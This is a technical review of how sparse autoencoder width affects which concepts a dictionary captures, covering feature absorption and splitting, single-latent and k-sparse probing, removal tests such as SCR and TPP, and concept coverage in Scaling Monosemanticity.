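The design also needs to stay the same across widths. In SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues found that absorption got worse with width in every design, though only slightly in Matryoshka SAEs. A series that starts with a narrow TopK SAE and ends with a wide Matryoshka SAE would therefore understate the loss of general concepts, and one that starts with a narrow Matryoshka SAE and ends with a wide TopK SAE would exaggerate it. SAEs with the same design name can still differ, as the two versions of the ReLU SAEs do.

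### Random seeds

Even with all these settings equal, two training runs produce different dictionaries. Choi and colleagues measured the difference by pairing each latent in one run with a latent in another, choosing the pairs so that their decoder directions matched as closely as possible overall. The mean cosine similarity of the pairs would be 1 for identical dictionaries. For TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M it was:

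| L0 | Width 3,072 | Width 6,144 | Width 12,288 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| 64 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| 128 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.61 |

Agreement falls as width or L0 grows. The size of the drop depends on the design and the model. At an L0 of about 64, agreement for ReLU SAEs on Pythia-160M fell only from 0.88 to 0.85 over the same widths. For TopK SAEs on CLIP, an image model, it fell from 0.80 to 0.48 at an L0 of 32.

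Concept recall can be more stable across seeds than the latents themselves. Choi and colleagues also probed the widest dictionaries on 113 yes-or-no tasks, using one latent per task. At an L0 of 128, where the dictionaries agreed least, the TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M had a mean score of 0.72 (where 0.5 is guessing), and the standard deviation across seeds rounded to 0.00. Different runs can evidently produce different latents that do about equally well on average.

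Concept recall can vary more than such a mean when several concepts lie near the pass mark. Suppose five of the 26 first letters are so close to the mark that each passes in half of all runs, independently of the others. The standard deviation of concept recall is then $\sqrt{5 \times 0.25}/26$, or 0.043, and the standard deviation of the difference between two widths with one run each is 0.061. A gap of 0.06 between a 16k and a 65k dictionary would be no larger than the typical difference between two runs at the same width.

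SAEBench offers little help with this, because its two models, seven designs, three widths and six L0 targets make 252 combinations, which leaves little room for repeated runs in a suite of "over 200" SAEs. Training on the same text in the same order removes one source of variation, but dictionaries of different widths still start from different random weights. Neighbouring L0 values can be a rough substitute for seeds, because a gap that appears at 40, 80 and 160 is less likely to be noise than one that appears only at 80. If new training is possible, three runs at each width would reduce the 0.061 to 0.035. A concept list ten times as long, with the same share of borderline concepts, would reduce it to 0.019 without any new training.

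## Rules that require a single latent for each concept

The simplest matching rule assigns each concept one latent and scores only that latent. It suits anyone who wants to monitor or change a concept through a single latent, but this kind of rule is the most vulnerable to splitting and absorption. Published single-latent results nevertheless differ on the effect of width. On the SAEBench dictionaries, the absorption score gets clearly worse as width grows, while k=1 probing results barely change.

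### Three ways to choose the latent

Applying a single-latent rule starts with choosing one latent from thousands. Chanin and colleagues mostly chose it by cosine similarity with a probe, then computed F1 from its firings on held-out tokens.

They also tried k=1 sparse probing, training one probe on the activations of all the latents and keeping the latent with the largest positive weight. The training loss included an L1 penalty, the sum of the weights' absolute values. This penalty holds a latent's weight at zero unless the latent improves the prediction on enough examples, so latents for single words tend to drop out.

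The third method is the best-F1 search that Klotz and colleagues used. It needs no probe, and no other single-latent method can reach a higher F1 on the examples used to choose the latent.

Chanin and colleagues got nearly the same F1 with the first two methods. For most letters, one or two latents were clearly more similar to the probe than the rest, and the researchers expect any reasonable method to find the same latent in such cases. They chose cosine similarity because it takes less computation. They did not test the best-F1 search, but it should usually find the same latent.

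The methods are more likely to select different latents after a split. If one latent fires on uppercase "L" and another on lowercase "l", small differences determine which one each method selects. The F1 may be similar either way, but a researcher tracking "the L latent" across widths could end up comparing the uppercase latent at one width with the lowercase latent at another.

Cosine similarity is safer for choosing a latent than for scoring it. Suppose a rule counts a concept as found when some latent's decoder direction has a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 with the concept's direction. In the absorption proof by Chanin and colleagues, the general latent's decoder direction stays the same however strong the absorption is. The concept would therefore count as found even if specific latents fired in place of the general one in 99% of its cases.

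The encoder direction does change. Extending the same proof to $c$ specific features that each absorb the general one completely, the general latent's encoder becomes

$$e_0 = v_0 - \sum_{i=1}^{c} v_i, \qquad \cos(e_0, v_0) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+c}}$$

Cosine similarity depends on the number of absorbing features, not on how many cases they cover. When one feature covers 90% of the cases, cosine similarity is 0.71 and example recall is 0.10. When forty features together cover 4% of the cases, cosine similarity drops to 0.16, but example recall is 0.96. A rule meant to detect absorption therefore has to count firings.

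### The first-letter experiment

Chanin and colleagues gave Gemma-2-2B prompts with a few solved examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by a new word to complete. The model does this well for tokens of any length, so the information must be somewhere in its activations. The researchers recorded the activation vector at the new word, trained a probe for each of the 26 letters on 80% of the tokens, and tested on the rest. They picked one latent per letter from each of the 16k and 65k Gemma Scope dictionaries.

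No dictionary matched the probe's F1. The probe and the dictionaries use the same activations, so the shortfall comes from the dictionary or from the restriction to one latent, not from the model. Single-latent F1 tended to be lower in the 65k dictionaries than in the 16k ones, so its mean falls with width over this range.

A mean F1 does not reveal why the latents fell short. With its F1 of 0.81, the "starts with S" latent that missed the word "short" would pass a mark of 0.8. It is latent 6510 in a layer 3 dictionary with an L0 of 59, and the "short" latent is number 1085. To find out how common such cases are, Chanin and colleagues defined an absorption rate for each letter:

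$$\text{absorption rate} = \frac{\text{tokens on which absorption occurs}}{\text{tokens that the probe correctly assigns to the letter}}$$

The numerator takes four steps:

1. Find the letter's main latents with k-sparse probing and the 0.03 threshold described earlier, so that an ordinary split does not count as absorption.
2. Collect the tokens that the probe classifies correctly but on which none of the main latents fire. If there are more than 200, take a random sample of 200.
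3. On each of these tokens, estimate how much switching off each latent would hurt the model's answer. The measure is the model's score for the correct letter minus its mean score for the other 25.
4. Count the token as absorbed if the most damaging latent has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe and an effect at least 1.0 larger than the runner-up's.

The word "short" passes easily because latent 1085 has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe and an effect above 6, while every other latent's effect is well below 0.5. The researchers set the thresholds by inspecting cases like this one. They think the exact values have little influence on the result, and suggest that any required lead between 0.5 and 3.0 would work as well as 1.0.

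The absorption rate was higher in wider and sparser dictionaries. It varied greatly by letter and showed no obvious pattern by layer. Chanin and colleagues also found absorption in dictionaries they trained on two other small models, Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, so absorption is not limited to Gemma Scope.

The rate is suitable for comparing widths because its denominator does not depend on the dictionary. The numerator is probably too low, as the researchers acknowledge, because it leaves out tokens on which the main latent still fires weakly and tokens on which several latents share the absorbed direction. If wider dictionaries spread absorption across more latents, the true rate rises more steeply with width than the measured rate.

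The method also stops working after layer 17 of the model's 26. By then the model has copied the letter from the word's position to the position where it gives its answer, so switching off a latent at the word has little effect.

### SAEBench's revised score

Karvonen and colleagues wanted a measure that worked at every layer, so they replaced the switching-off test with a geometric one. They also found by inspection that in some dictionaries most absorption was partial or shared among several latents. Their revised score gives each token a fraction in place of a yes or no:

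$$\text{score} = \frac{A}{A+M}, \qquad A = \sum_{i \in S_{\text{abs}}} a_i\, d_i \cdot p, \qquad M = \sum_{i \in S_{\text{main}}} a_i\, d_i \cdot p$$

$a_i$ is the activation of latent $i$, $d_i$ is its unit decoder direction and $p$ is the unit probe direction. $M$ is the amount of the letter's direction that the main latents supply, and $A$ is the amount that the absorbing latents supply. A token scores zero if $M$ accounts for all of that direction in the model's activation. The final score is the mean over all tokens that the probe classifies correctly. SAEBench reports one minus this mean, so higher is better on its charts.

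The criteria for an absorbing latent have become much looser. The middle column below comes from the first SAEBench release, which Karvonen and colleagues describe in the accompanying post.

| | Chanin and colleagues | SAEBench, December 2024 | SAEBench, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main latents | all silent | fail to classify the token | supply less of the letter's direction than the activation contains |
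| Evidence for an absorbing latent | effect leads by at least 1.0 | supplies at least 40% of the letter's direction | supplies any positive amount |
| Minimum cosine similarity with the probe | 0.025 | 0.025 | none |
| Absorbing latents per token | one | one | any number |

Under the 2025 defaults, any latent outside the main group can count as absorbing, so a 65k dictionary has 16 times as many candidates as a 4k one. The larger pool does not by itself produce a higher (worse) score, because a latent that doesn't fire adds nothing to $A$, and at an L0 of 80 about 80 latents fire on a token at either width.

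The firing latents still produce some background, because $A$ sums positive contributions and ignores negative ones. Suppose one main latent has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the probe, and 79 others point in random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions. If all 80 have an activation of 1, the others contribute about 0.0083 each on average, or 0.66 in total, compared with 0.6 from the main latent. A token could then score about 0.5 without any absorption.

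This figure is only an illustration, because real latents do not point in random directions or fire equally strongly. The background should grow with L0, but Karvonen and colleagues found less absorption at higher L0, so the background cannot explain that trend. It could still distort a comparison between dictionaries of different widths if their L0 also differs.

Splitting makes the score depend more directly on width. The main group can contain at most ten latents. Suppose a letter splits into equal parts, each with its own latent and no false firings. With ten parts, all ten latents are in the main group and the score is 0. With 20 parts, ten latents are left out and half the tokens score 1, for a mean of 0.5. With 40 parts, the mean is 0.75. No general latent that could have a gap remains in any of these cases, so the score counts fine splitting as absorption. The absorption rate of Chanin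 and colleagues has the same weakness, though their probes went up to 15 latents.

The 2025 defaults also count cases that the dictionary misses altogether. If the main latents are silent, $M$ is zero and the score is 1 as soon as any other latent makes a tiny positive contribution. In the earlier invented example, concept A had 1,000 tokens, and every dictionary left 100 of them uncovered. If the probe recognises all 1,000 and there is no other background, the two measures give:

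| Concept A | Narrow | Middle | Wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate, Chanin and colleagues | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Absorption score, SAEBench 2025 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

The rise is the same here only because each dictionary misses the same number of tokens. If narrow dictionaries miss more, their scores start higher and the rise with width looks smaller.

In SAEBench, the absorption score rose only slightly with dictionary width for Matryoshka SAEs, but more for the other designs. If a larger dictionary raised the score automatically, it would have risen as much for Matryoshka SAEs. The trend therefore reflects a real change in how the other designs divide up the letters, although some of that change may be splitting. Karvonen and colleagues also found worse absorption at larger widths in Gemma Scope, from 16k to 1M latents on both Gemma models.

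### Why k=1 probing hardly changes with width

SAEBench also scores single latents on its 35 yes-or-no tasks. For each task, Karvonen and colleagues run 4,000 training texts and 1,000 test texts, each up to 128 tokens long, through the dictionary and average each latent's activation over each text's tokens. The classifier's only input is the selected latent's average.

The resulting accuracies varied little across dictionary designs, widths and sparsities. However, the dictionaries clearly beat a classifier that uses the coordinates of the model's activation vector directly, which scored 0.65 at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B.

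Probing with k=1 can also rank designs very differently from the absorption score. Among the 65k dictionaries, ReLU SAEs with an L0 above 200 did best on k=1 probing, but ReLU was the worst design for absorption.

Much of the difference probably lies in the concepts. A text in French or a biography of a nurse contains many tokens that indicate the concept, so a latent can miss most of them and its average over the text can still identify the concept. Suppose a latent fires on 30% of the tokens in positive texts and 2% in negative ones, and absorption then lowers the 30% to 10%. The latent has lost two thirds of its true firings. But if firings are independent, a 128-token text now has about 13 firings when positive and between two and three when negative, so a cut-off at seven still classifies about 98% of texts correctly. Real firings come in clusters, so the actual loss of accuracy would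 be larger, but averaging still hides many of the missed firings.

First letters lack this protection because each test case is a single token, so a latent that doesn't fire on it misses the whole case. Each letter also begins many words, and latents for those specific words can absorb it. Both absorption measures draw their tokens from the model's vocabulary, where a rare word counts as much as a common one. Common words are probably the most likely to get their own latents, so absorption could affect a larger share of tokens in ordinary text than in these tests.

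Choosing the latent again at each width flattens the probing curve further, because a more specific latent can replace a general one that deteriorates. For example, a latent for hospital vocabulary might identify nurses' biographies nearly as well as the nursing latent in a narrower dictionary did. Accuracy would then barely change, even though the wider dictionary no longer had a latent for nursing.

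Noise also makes it harder to turn these accuracies into concept recall. With a test set of 1,000 texts, the measured accuracy on a single task has a standard error of 0.013 if the true accuracy is 0.8. That error has little effect on a mean over 35 tasks, but it can change whether a task passes when the differences between widths are this small. Some width effects still appear in the mean, such as the poor results of wider dictionaries in early layers.

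### Two earlier measures

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, used a similar test and found that width generally helped. They assembled 61 yes-or-no tasks, including sentiment, language and occupation. For each task they trained a separate one-input classifier on every latent and kept the lowest loss:

$$\min_{i,w,b}\; -\mathbb{E}\big[\,y\log s(wz_i+b) + (1-y)\log(1-s(wz_i+b))\,\big]$$

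Here $y$ is the label, $s$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, and $w$ and $b$ are the classifier's weight and offset. The result is called the probe loss, and in GPT-2 small it generally improved as the number of latents grew.

Two details of this measure favour wide dictionaries. First, the formula takes the best result over all latents, so a wider dictionary has more chances to produce a good one, by learning or by luck. Second, $z_i$ is the latent's value before the TopK step, so a general latent still has a usable value even if a more specific one has pushed it out of the top $K$. The measure can therefore count a concept as well represented even though its latent would not fire.

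Gao and colleagues also tracked the probe loss while they trained dictionaries of up to 16 million latents on GPT-4. The loss improved throughout training, but the relevant latents in the largest dictionary only began to develop after around 10 billion tokens, so that width would have looked much worse at an early checkpoint. The researchers called the measure "quite noisy" even with 61 tasks, and warned that it relies on strong assumptions about which features are natural.

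Board games avoid that last difficulty. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) used language models trained only on transcripts of chess or Othello games. The chess model, trained on 16 million human games, predicts a legal move 99.8% of the time, and a linear probe can recover the positions of the pieces from its activations.

The concepts on the list, such as a knight on a given square, are exact facts about the position, and the probe confirms that the model represents them. Karvonen and colleagues' coverage measure scores dictionaries against such board properties. If no single latent matches one of them, the cause is unlikely to be a bad label or a concept the model doesn't represent. But Karvonen and colleagues note that their metrics cannot be applied to language models, so the results do not settle how width affects recall of concepts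 in ordinary text.

### What a fall in the curve means

Absorption has to be extensive before a single-latent rule with a pass mark on F1 will register it. If a latent with no false firings loses a share $\alpha$ of its cases,

$$F_1 = \frac{2(1-\alpha)}{2-\alpha}$$

With a pass mark of 0.8, a concept fails only once its latent misses more than a third of its examples, and with a pass mark of 0.5 the latent can miss up to two thirds. A concept-recall curve can therefore stay flat while absorption rises steadily, then drop when many concepts fall below the mark together. Reporting mean example recall alongside the number of concepts that pass would show the earlier decline.

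When recall falls as dictionaries get wider, it matters to anyone who wants to control the model through one latent. Chanin and colleagues tried to make Gemma-2-2B name the wrong first letter by setting the true letter's latent to zero and raising another letter's latent to its usual level. This worked better with 16k dictionaries than with 65k ones. The best dictionaries, in layers 7 to 9, often changed the answer, but the edit worked completely on some tokens and not at all on others, which the averages don't show. Absorption would produce this pattern, because zeroing the "starts with S" latent does nothing on a word where it was already inactive.

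Single-latent F1 can fall even when the dictionary retains the information, as the "short" latent illustrates. Running the original probe on the dictionary's reconstructions at each width can test for this. If the probe still detects the letter while F1 falls, the information is still there but spread over more latents. If the probe also fails, the dictionary has lost it.

Precision helps narrow down the cause. If it falls, the likelier explanations are a higher L0 or a latent that mixes in another concept. If it holds steady, adding a second latent can distinguish splitting from absorption. F1 rises sharply if the concept has split into two large parts, but barely changes if dozens of single-word latents have each taken over a few cases.

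## Rules that credit a group of latents

A rule that credits a group of latents can still count a concept as found after it has split across several latents, but the researcher has to decide how large the group may be. This limit can change whether measured recall rises or falls as the dictionary gets wider, and a generous limit can count a concept as found when the dictionary has not isolated it.

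### Probing with several latents

A k-sparse probe with k above 1 can combine latents that each cover part of a concept. Chanin and colleagues try every k from 1 to 15, while Karvonen and colleagues use k=1, 2 and 5 in SAEBench. SAEBench ranks each latent separately by mean activation, so the group can include latents that fire on the same examples and add little to one another.

In a 16k Gemma Scope dictionary for layer 0 of Gemma-2-2B, with an L0 of 105, "starts with L" splits into a lowercase and an uppercase latent. Latent 7112 fires on lowercase tokens, such as the "li" in "Søli", and latent 7657 fires on uppercase ones, such as "LIFT" and "Louise". Adding a second latent to the probe (k=1 to k=2) raised its F1 by about 0.08, and each latent after that added less than 0.01. For the letter N, one latent did nearly as well as a small group, and even the second added less than 0.01.

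A gain of 0.08 is much smaller than the rise from 0.67 to 1 that a clean, even split would produce. Without false firings, a rise from 0.92 to 1 would mean that one latent covered about 85% of the tokens. The real latents are less tidy, but the small gain suggests that one of them covered most of the tokens, perhaps because the vocabulary has more lowercase L-tokens than uppercase ones.

### Stopping when the gain is small

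Chanin and colleagues chose their threshold of 0.03 for adding another latent by inspecting cases like this one. Splits typically gave jumps of 0.05 to 0.1, and they found that any threshold between 0.01 and 0.05 separated these jumps from the small gains that follow. By this measure, splits were more common in sparser dictionaries, so group size depends on L0 as well as width.

The rule works well when a concept has split into a few large parts. It breaks down when the parts are small. Suppose a concept has $m$ equal parts, each with its own latent and no false firings. If the group already has $k$ of them, the next one raises F1 by

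$$\frac{2(k+1)}{m+k+1}-\frac{2k}{m+k}=\frac{2m}{(m+k)(m+k+1)}$$

With a threshold of 0.03 and no upper limit on k, the rule gives these groups:

| Equal parts | Latents in the group | F1 of the group |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.00 |
| 20 | 17 | 0.92 |
| 40 | 12 | 0.46 |
| 60 | 3 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.02 |

As a concept splits into more parts, the group grows and then shrinks back to a single latent, because adding any one latent no longer raises F1 by 0.03. A group size of 1 can therefore mean either that the concept has one good latent or that it has split into many parts. Plotting the group's F1 alongside its size at each width would help distinguish the two cases.

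### Why a fixed k is not neutral

Fixing k in advance avoids this collapse but creates a different dependence on width. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a concept has two equal parts in a 4k dictionary and that the number of parts doubles whenever width grows fourfold. The F1 of the best group is then:

| Width | Parts | k=1 | k=5 | k=50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4k | 2 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
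| 16k | 4 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 65k | 8 | 0.22 | 0.77 | 1.00 |
| 262k | 16 | 0.12 | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| 1M | 32 | 0.06 | 0.27 | 1.00 |

With a pass mark of 0.8, the concept fails at every width when k=1 and passes at every width when k=50. When k=5, it passes in the narrower dictionaries and fails in the wider ones. If every concept on a list behaved this way, the same dictionaries could give a recall curve that stays at zero, falls, or stays at one, depending on k.

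Setting k very high is no solution, because the test then stops measuring whether the dictionary isolates the concept. The decoder adds up directions, so for any probe direction $w$

$$w\cdot\hat{a} = w\cdot b_D + \sum_i (w\cdot d_i)\,z_i$$

where $d_i$ is the decoder direction of latent $i$. A classifier that may use every latent can copy any linear probe on the reconstruction by giving latent $i$ the weight $w\cdot d_i$. It will succeed whenever the reconstruction preserves the concept, even if thousands of latents each carry a sliver of it. Wider dictionaries generally reconstruct activations better, so the curve for a very large k may well rise with width while the concept becomes harder to find in any small set of latents.

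### Published results at different k

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested the widest range of k, training probes on 113 yes-or-no datasets with k from 1 to 512. They used Gemma Scope dictionaries of 16k to 1M latents for layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B. They scored each probe by AUC, the probability that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.

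In a dictionary of 131k latents, AUC rose with k on almost every dataset. On a few datasets it jumped sharply at some value of k, as it did for the letter L, but on most it rose fairly smoothly. The gain-threshold rule can miss smooth growth, because a hundred latents can together raise AUC a lot without any one of them adding 0.03.

Width made much less difference than k. Averaged over datasets, k and L0, narrower dictionaries did better, but the slope was almost zero. Width could still matter at a particular k. The values of k doubled from 1 to 512, so half of them were 32 or more, and a fall with width at small k could be offset by a rise at large k. Gemma Scope's L0 values also differ between widths, so the average compares dictionaries of unequal sparsity.

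Kantamneni and colleagues used groups of k=16 and k=128 latents for their main comparisons, but logistic regression on the model's own activations still did better on average. They read only the last token of each text, so a latent's activity on earlier tokens did not count, whereas SAEBench averages over tokens.

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, trained eight SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, doubling the width from 768 to 98,304. They probed each SAE on eight datasets, using either the top latent or the top 50. With the top latent alone, they describe the relationship between width and accuracy as complex and dependent on the dataset. They also plot accuracy for the top 50, but don't say whether it generally rises or falls with width, or how much it differs from the accuracy of the top latent.

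The gap between single-latent and top-50 accuracy is worth measuring separately for each dataset. If it grows with dictionary width because single-latent accuracy falls while top-50 accuracy holds steady, the concept has probably spread over more latents. If both fall, the dictionary may have lost the information. These SAEs suit the comparison because all eight had the same 300 million training tokens, and L0 stayed between 42.4 and 43.9 at widths of 3,072 and above. L0 was only 35.2 at 768 latents, so results at the narrow end reflect differences in both width and sparsity.

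SAEBench compares k=1, 2 and 5 at a width of 65k. Accuracy improved with more latents, and their advantage over principal component analysis (PCA) grew substantially between k=1 and k=5. PCA finds the directions along which activations vary most, and Karvonen and colleagues treated each one as a latent. The growing advantage suggests that the extra latents carry concept information that a few PCA directions lack. The comparison covers only one width, so it doesn't show whether a second or fifth latent helps wide dictionaries more than narrow ones. Running the same probes on the public 4k and 16k dictionaries would show this.

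### Reporting the smallest sufficient group

A third way to handle group size is to set a target and report how many latents it takes to reach it. An ordinary probe supplies a natural target, since it uses the same activations and its score does not depend on the dictionary. If $P_c$ is the probe's score for concept $c$, $g$ is the score from guessing and $S_c(k,W)$ is the score of the best k latents at width $W$, the smallest sufficient group is

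$$k^*_c(W) = \min\{k : S_c(k,W) - g \ge q\,(P_c - g)\}$$

where $q$ is the required share, such as 0.9. Subtracting $g$ matters for accuracy and AUC. If a probe has an AUC of 0.95, 90% of the raw score is 0.855, but 90% of the improvement over guessing requires 0.905.

Concept A from the invented example shows how the three approaches differ. It had one latent in the narrow dictionary, two halves in the middle one, and two smaller halves plus 40 word latents in the wide one. Suppose an ordinary probe has an F1 of 0.95 and the target is 90% of that, with $g$ set to zero for simplicity:

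| Concept A | Narrow | Middle | Wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit of three latents: F1 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.67 |
| Gain above 0.03: latents in the group | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Gain above 0.03: F1 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.66 |
| Latents needed for 90% of the probe's F1 | 1 | 2 | 29 |

F1 falls at the wide dictionary under both the fixed limit and the gain threshold, but neither result shows whether the missing part can be recovered. The bottom row shows that it can, using 29 latents. That may be too many for someone who wants to read every latent in the group, though the number may not matter for an automatic monitor.

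As long as scores do not fall when k grows, the size of the smallest sufficient group also determines concept recall at every fixed k. For example, the share of concepts with $k^*_c(W) \le 5$ is the concept recall of a k=5 rule with the same target. Publishing $k^*$ for every concept and width therefore lets readers draw the recall curve for any fixed k. Concepts that never reach the target need a separate count, because leaving them out would make a dictionary look better each time it failed to capture a concept with a group of any size.

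A low $k^*$ does not guarantee that the latents are about the concept. Kantamneni and colleagues examined the top eight latents for detecting the phrase "living room" in English sentences. One, for living rooms and parlors, had an AUC of 1.0 by itself. Another, described as responding to technical terms about computer systems, had an AUC of 0.92 on held-out English examples but 0.45 on a test set whose language the researchers had changed. Using only the most relevant latent instead of all eight raised AUC on the changed test set by 0.024. A group can therefore reach its target with latents that respond to a quirk of the dataset, and larger groups can include more of them.

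### Removing a concept with a budget of latents

Removal tests set a stricter standard for a group of latents than detection does. They set the chosen latents' activations to zero and measure whether the concept disappears while others remain. A removal test is also a group rule, because it can zero several latents, up to a limit. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2024) introduced the two removal tests that SAEBench later adopted.

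Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts from a classifier that has learned the wrong thing. For example, the researchers train it to tell professors from nurses using only biographies of male professors and female nurses, so it learns gender along with profession. They then switch off the latents most closely tied to gender and test the classifier on a balanced set of biographies. The score is

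$$S_{\text{SCR}} = \frac{A_{\text{abl}} - A_{\text{base}}}{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{base}}}$$

where $A_{\text{base}}$ is the accuracy before switching anything off, $A_{\text{abl}}$ is the accuracy afterwards and $A_{\text{oracle}}$ is the accuracy of a probe trained directly on profession. If accuracy rises from 0.62 to 0.78 and the directly trained probe reaches 0.94, the score is 0.5. SAEBench uses four pairs of professions, and four pairs of product categories in which the unwanted signal is the sentiment of the review.

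Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) needs no biased classifier. It trains a probe for each of several classes, such as accountant, architect and dentist, then switches off the latents for one class at a time. Let $A_j$ be the original accuracy of the probe for class $j$, and $A_{i,j}$ its accuracy after the latents for class $i$ are off. Written in terms of losses of accuracy, the score is

$$S_{\text{TPP}} = \operatorname{mean}_{i}\,(A_i - A_{i,i}) - \operatorname{mean}_{i\neq j}\,(A_j - A_{i,j})$$

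A high score means that switching off the dentist latents harms the dentist probe but has little effect on the others. SAEBench prints the differences in the opposite order, which would make a good score negative, so anyone implementing it should check the sign. The 2024 paper also takes maxima where SAEBench takes means, so their scores are not interchangeable.

Both tests choose latents by attribution, which for latent $i$ and a probe with direction $p$ is

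$$I_i = (d_i\cdot p)\,(\bar{z}_i^{+} - \bar{z}_i^{-})$$

Here $\bar{z}_i^{+}$ and $\bar{z}_i^{-}$ are the latent's mean activations on positive and negative examples. A latent ranks highly if it fires more on the concept and shifts the model's activations in the probe's direction. SCR uses the absolute value of $I_i$, while TPP keeps only latents that contribute towards the class. In the 2024 paper, Karvonen and colleagues also tried using a language model to discard latents that seemed irrelevant. The filtered and unfiltered scores correlated at 0.81 for SCR and 0.88 for TPP, and SAEBench omits the filter.

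Attribution tends to miss absorbing latents such as the one for "short", because a latent that fires on only one word contributes little on average. If a wide dictionary has hundreds of such latents for a concept, switching off at most 20 leaves most of them on.

That matters more for removal than for detection. A biography may reveal gender through a pronoun, a first name or a word such as "actress". One latent that responds to any of these cues can be enough to detect gender, but removing gender requires finding the latents for all of them. This probably helps explain why k=1 probing barely changes with width on the SAEBench dictionaries while SCR gets worse in most designs.

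A wider dictionary can also combine concepts in a single latent, as an example from Leask and colleagues shows. A narrow dictionary has six latents, one for each of three colours and three shapes. A wider one has nine, one for each combination, so it needs only one latent to represent a blue square. The three latents for blue objects together detect blue perfectly. But switching them off also removes the shape of every blue object, so if all combinations are equally common, a probe for squares loses a third of its cases. Both dictionaries therefore get a perfect score for blue with a k=3 probe, but the wider one scores lower on a removal test. A latent for female nurses would cause the same problem in SCR.

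Neither test gives concept recall directly, because both report means. To calculate recall from them, a researcher would have to set a pass mark for each pair or class separately. SCR has only eight pairs, so one pair crossing the mark changes concept recall by 0.125.

### How removal changes with width

SAEBench tests budgets of 5, 10, 20, 50, 100 and 500 latents and uses 20 for its main results. From 4k to 65k latents, SCR fell in most designs but generally improved in Matryoshka SAEs. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that feature splitting causes the fall and that Matryoshka SAEs avoid it. On Gemma Scope, SCR and TPP got worse at larger widths, up to 1M latents, in both Gemma models. Leask and colleagues found that, with up to 50 latents switched off, TPP generally fell as their GPT-2 dictionaries got wider, though not at every step.

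The decline appears in three sets of dictionaries with different training recipes, so it is unlikely to be specific to one set. It is less clear how widely the Matryoshka exception holds, since the Matryoshka dictionaries' advantage on SCR did not appear on Pythia-160M.

After switching off latents, SAEBench adds back the part of each activation that the dictionary failed to reconstruct, so the test cannot remove any gender information in that part. Narrow dictionaries usually leave more unreconstructed, which should, if anything, give wide dictionaries an advantage, yet the narrow ones did better in most designs.

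One objection to comparing widths at a fixed budget is that 20 latents is about 0.5% of a 4k dictionary but only 0.03% of a 65k one. Karvonen and colleagues responded by measuring the change in SCR from 16k to 65k at all six budgets, and they report that designs without a hierarchy still got worse. However, the caption of the figure showing these results lists ReLU SAEs as improving along with Matryoshka SAEs, which conflicts with the paper's claim elsewhere that only Matryoshka SAEs improve. ReLU SAEs had the lowest SCR scores of any design and Matryoshka SAEs the highest, so an improvement with width can start from a very low score.

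The sweep only partly answers the objection. If the wider dictionary merely needed 50 latents where the narrower one needed 20, its disadvantage should shrink or vanish at larger budgets. But every comparison gives both widths the same number of latents, so the fraction of latents used in the 65k dictionary is always a quarter of that in the 16k dictionary. Comparing a budget of 5 at 16k with a budget of 20 at 65k would equalise the fractions, and SAEBench includes both budgets.

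Matryoshka SAEs provide better evidence against the objection. Their budget shrinks as a share of the dictionary, as it does in other designs, but their scores generally improve. The share may also be the wrong quantity to equalise. Most latents in a wide dictionary have nothing to do with gender, so the number of latents that carry the concept determines the necessary budget.

If splitting has increased that number, a lower score at a budget of 20 is a disadvantage for someone who can inspect only 20 latents, but it doesn't mean that the wide dictionary has lost the concept. Reporting the smallest budget that achieves a set SCR score, such as 0.5, would distinguish a split concept from a lost one, as $k^*$ does for probing. The search should stop well below 500, because SAEBench's differences between designs were consistent at budgets from 5 to 50 but not at 500. In the 2024 paper, Karvonen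 and colleagues chose the budget by raising it until dictionaries differed significantly, and larger models needed larger budgets. They call the best choice an open problem, because nobody knows how many latents a good dictionary should use for a concept.

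## When wider dictionaries gain concepts

Most of the curves so far fell or stayed level as dictionaries got wider, and most were for general concepts such as first letters, professions and gender. Lists of specific named things, such as cities or chemical elements, tend to give rising curves. How much we can trust the rise depends on what the matching rule checks about each latent.

### Anthropic's count of named concepts

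The best-known count comes from *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), in which Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic trained three ReLU SAEs on the middle layer of the company's Claude 3 Sonnet model. The SAEs had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, and outsiders cannot run them.

In the coverage study in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, the team decided in three steps whether a dictionary had a latent for a concept:

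1. Give the model a short phrase that ends in the concept, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and record which latents fire on the last token.
2. Take the five latents with the strongest activations and have Claude 3 Sonnet write an explanation of what each one fires on.
3. Have a human rater check whether any explanation names the concept, or some subset of it, as the most important part.

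An explanation about mid-20th-century physicists such as Feynman would fail. One about mid-20th-century physicists and especially Feynman would just pass.

Coverage rose with width, but even the widest dictionary missed many concepts. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough and name tens of streets in many of them, yet the team found latents in the 34M dictionary for only about 60% of the boroughs. They report the shares for the narrower dictionaries only in plots.

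### Frequency and the width a concept needs

The team took 100 to 200 concepts from each of four categories (elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables) and estimated how often each name appeared in text similar to the SAEs' training data. They chose single-word names with few other meanings, though the count for "lead" still includes uses that don't refer to the metal. Common names almost always had a latent, while rare ones mostly did not. Wider dictionaries had latents for rarer names.

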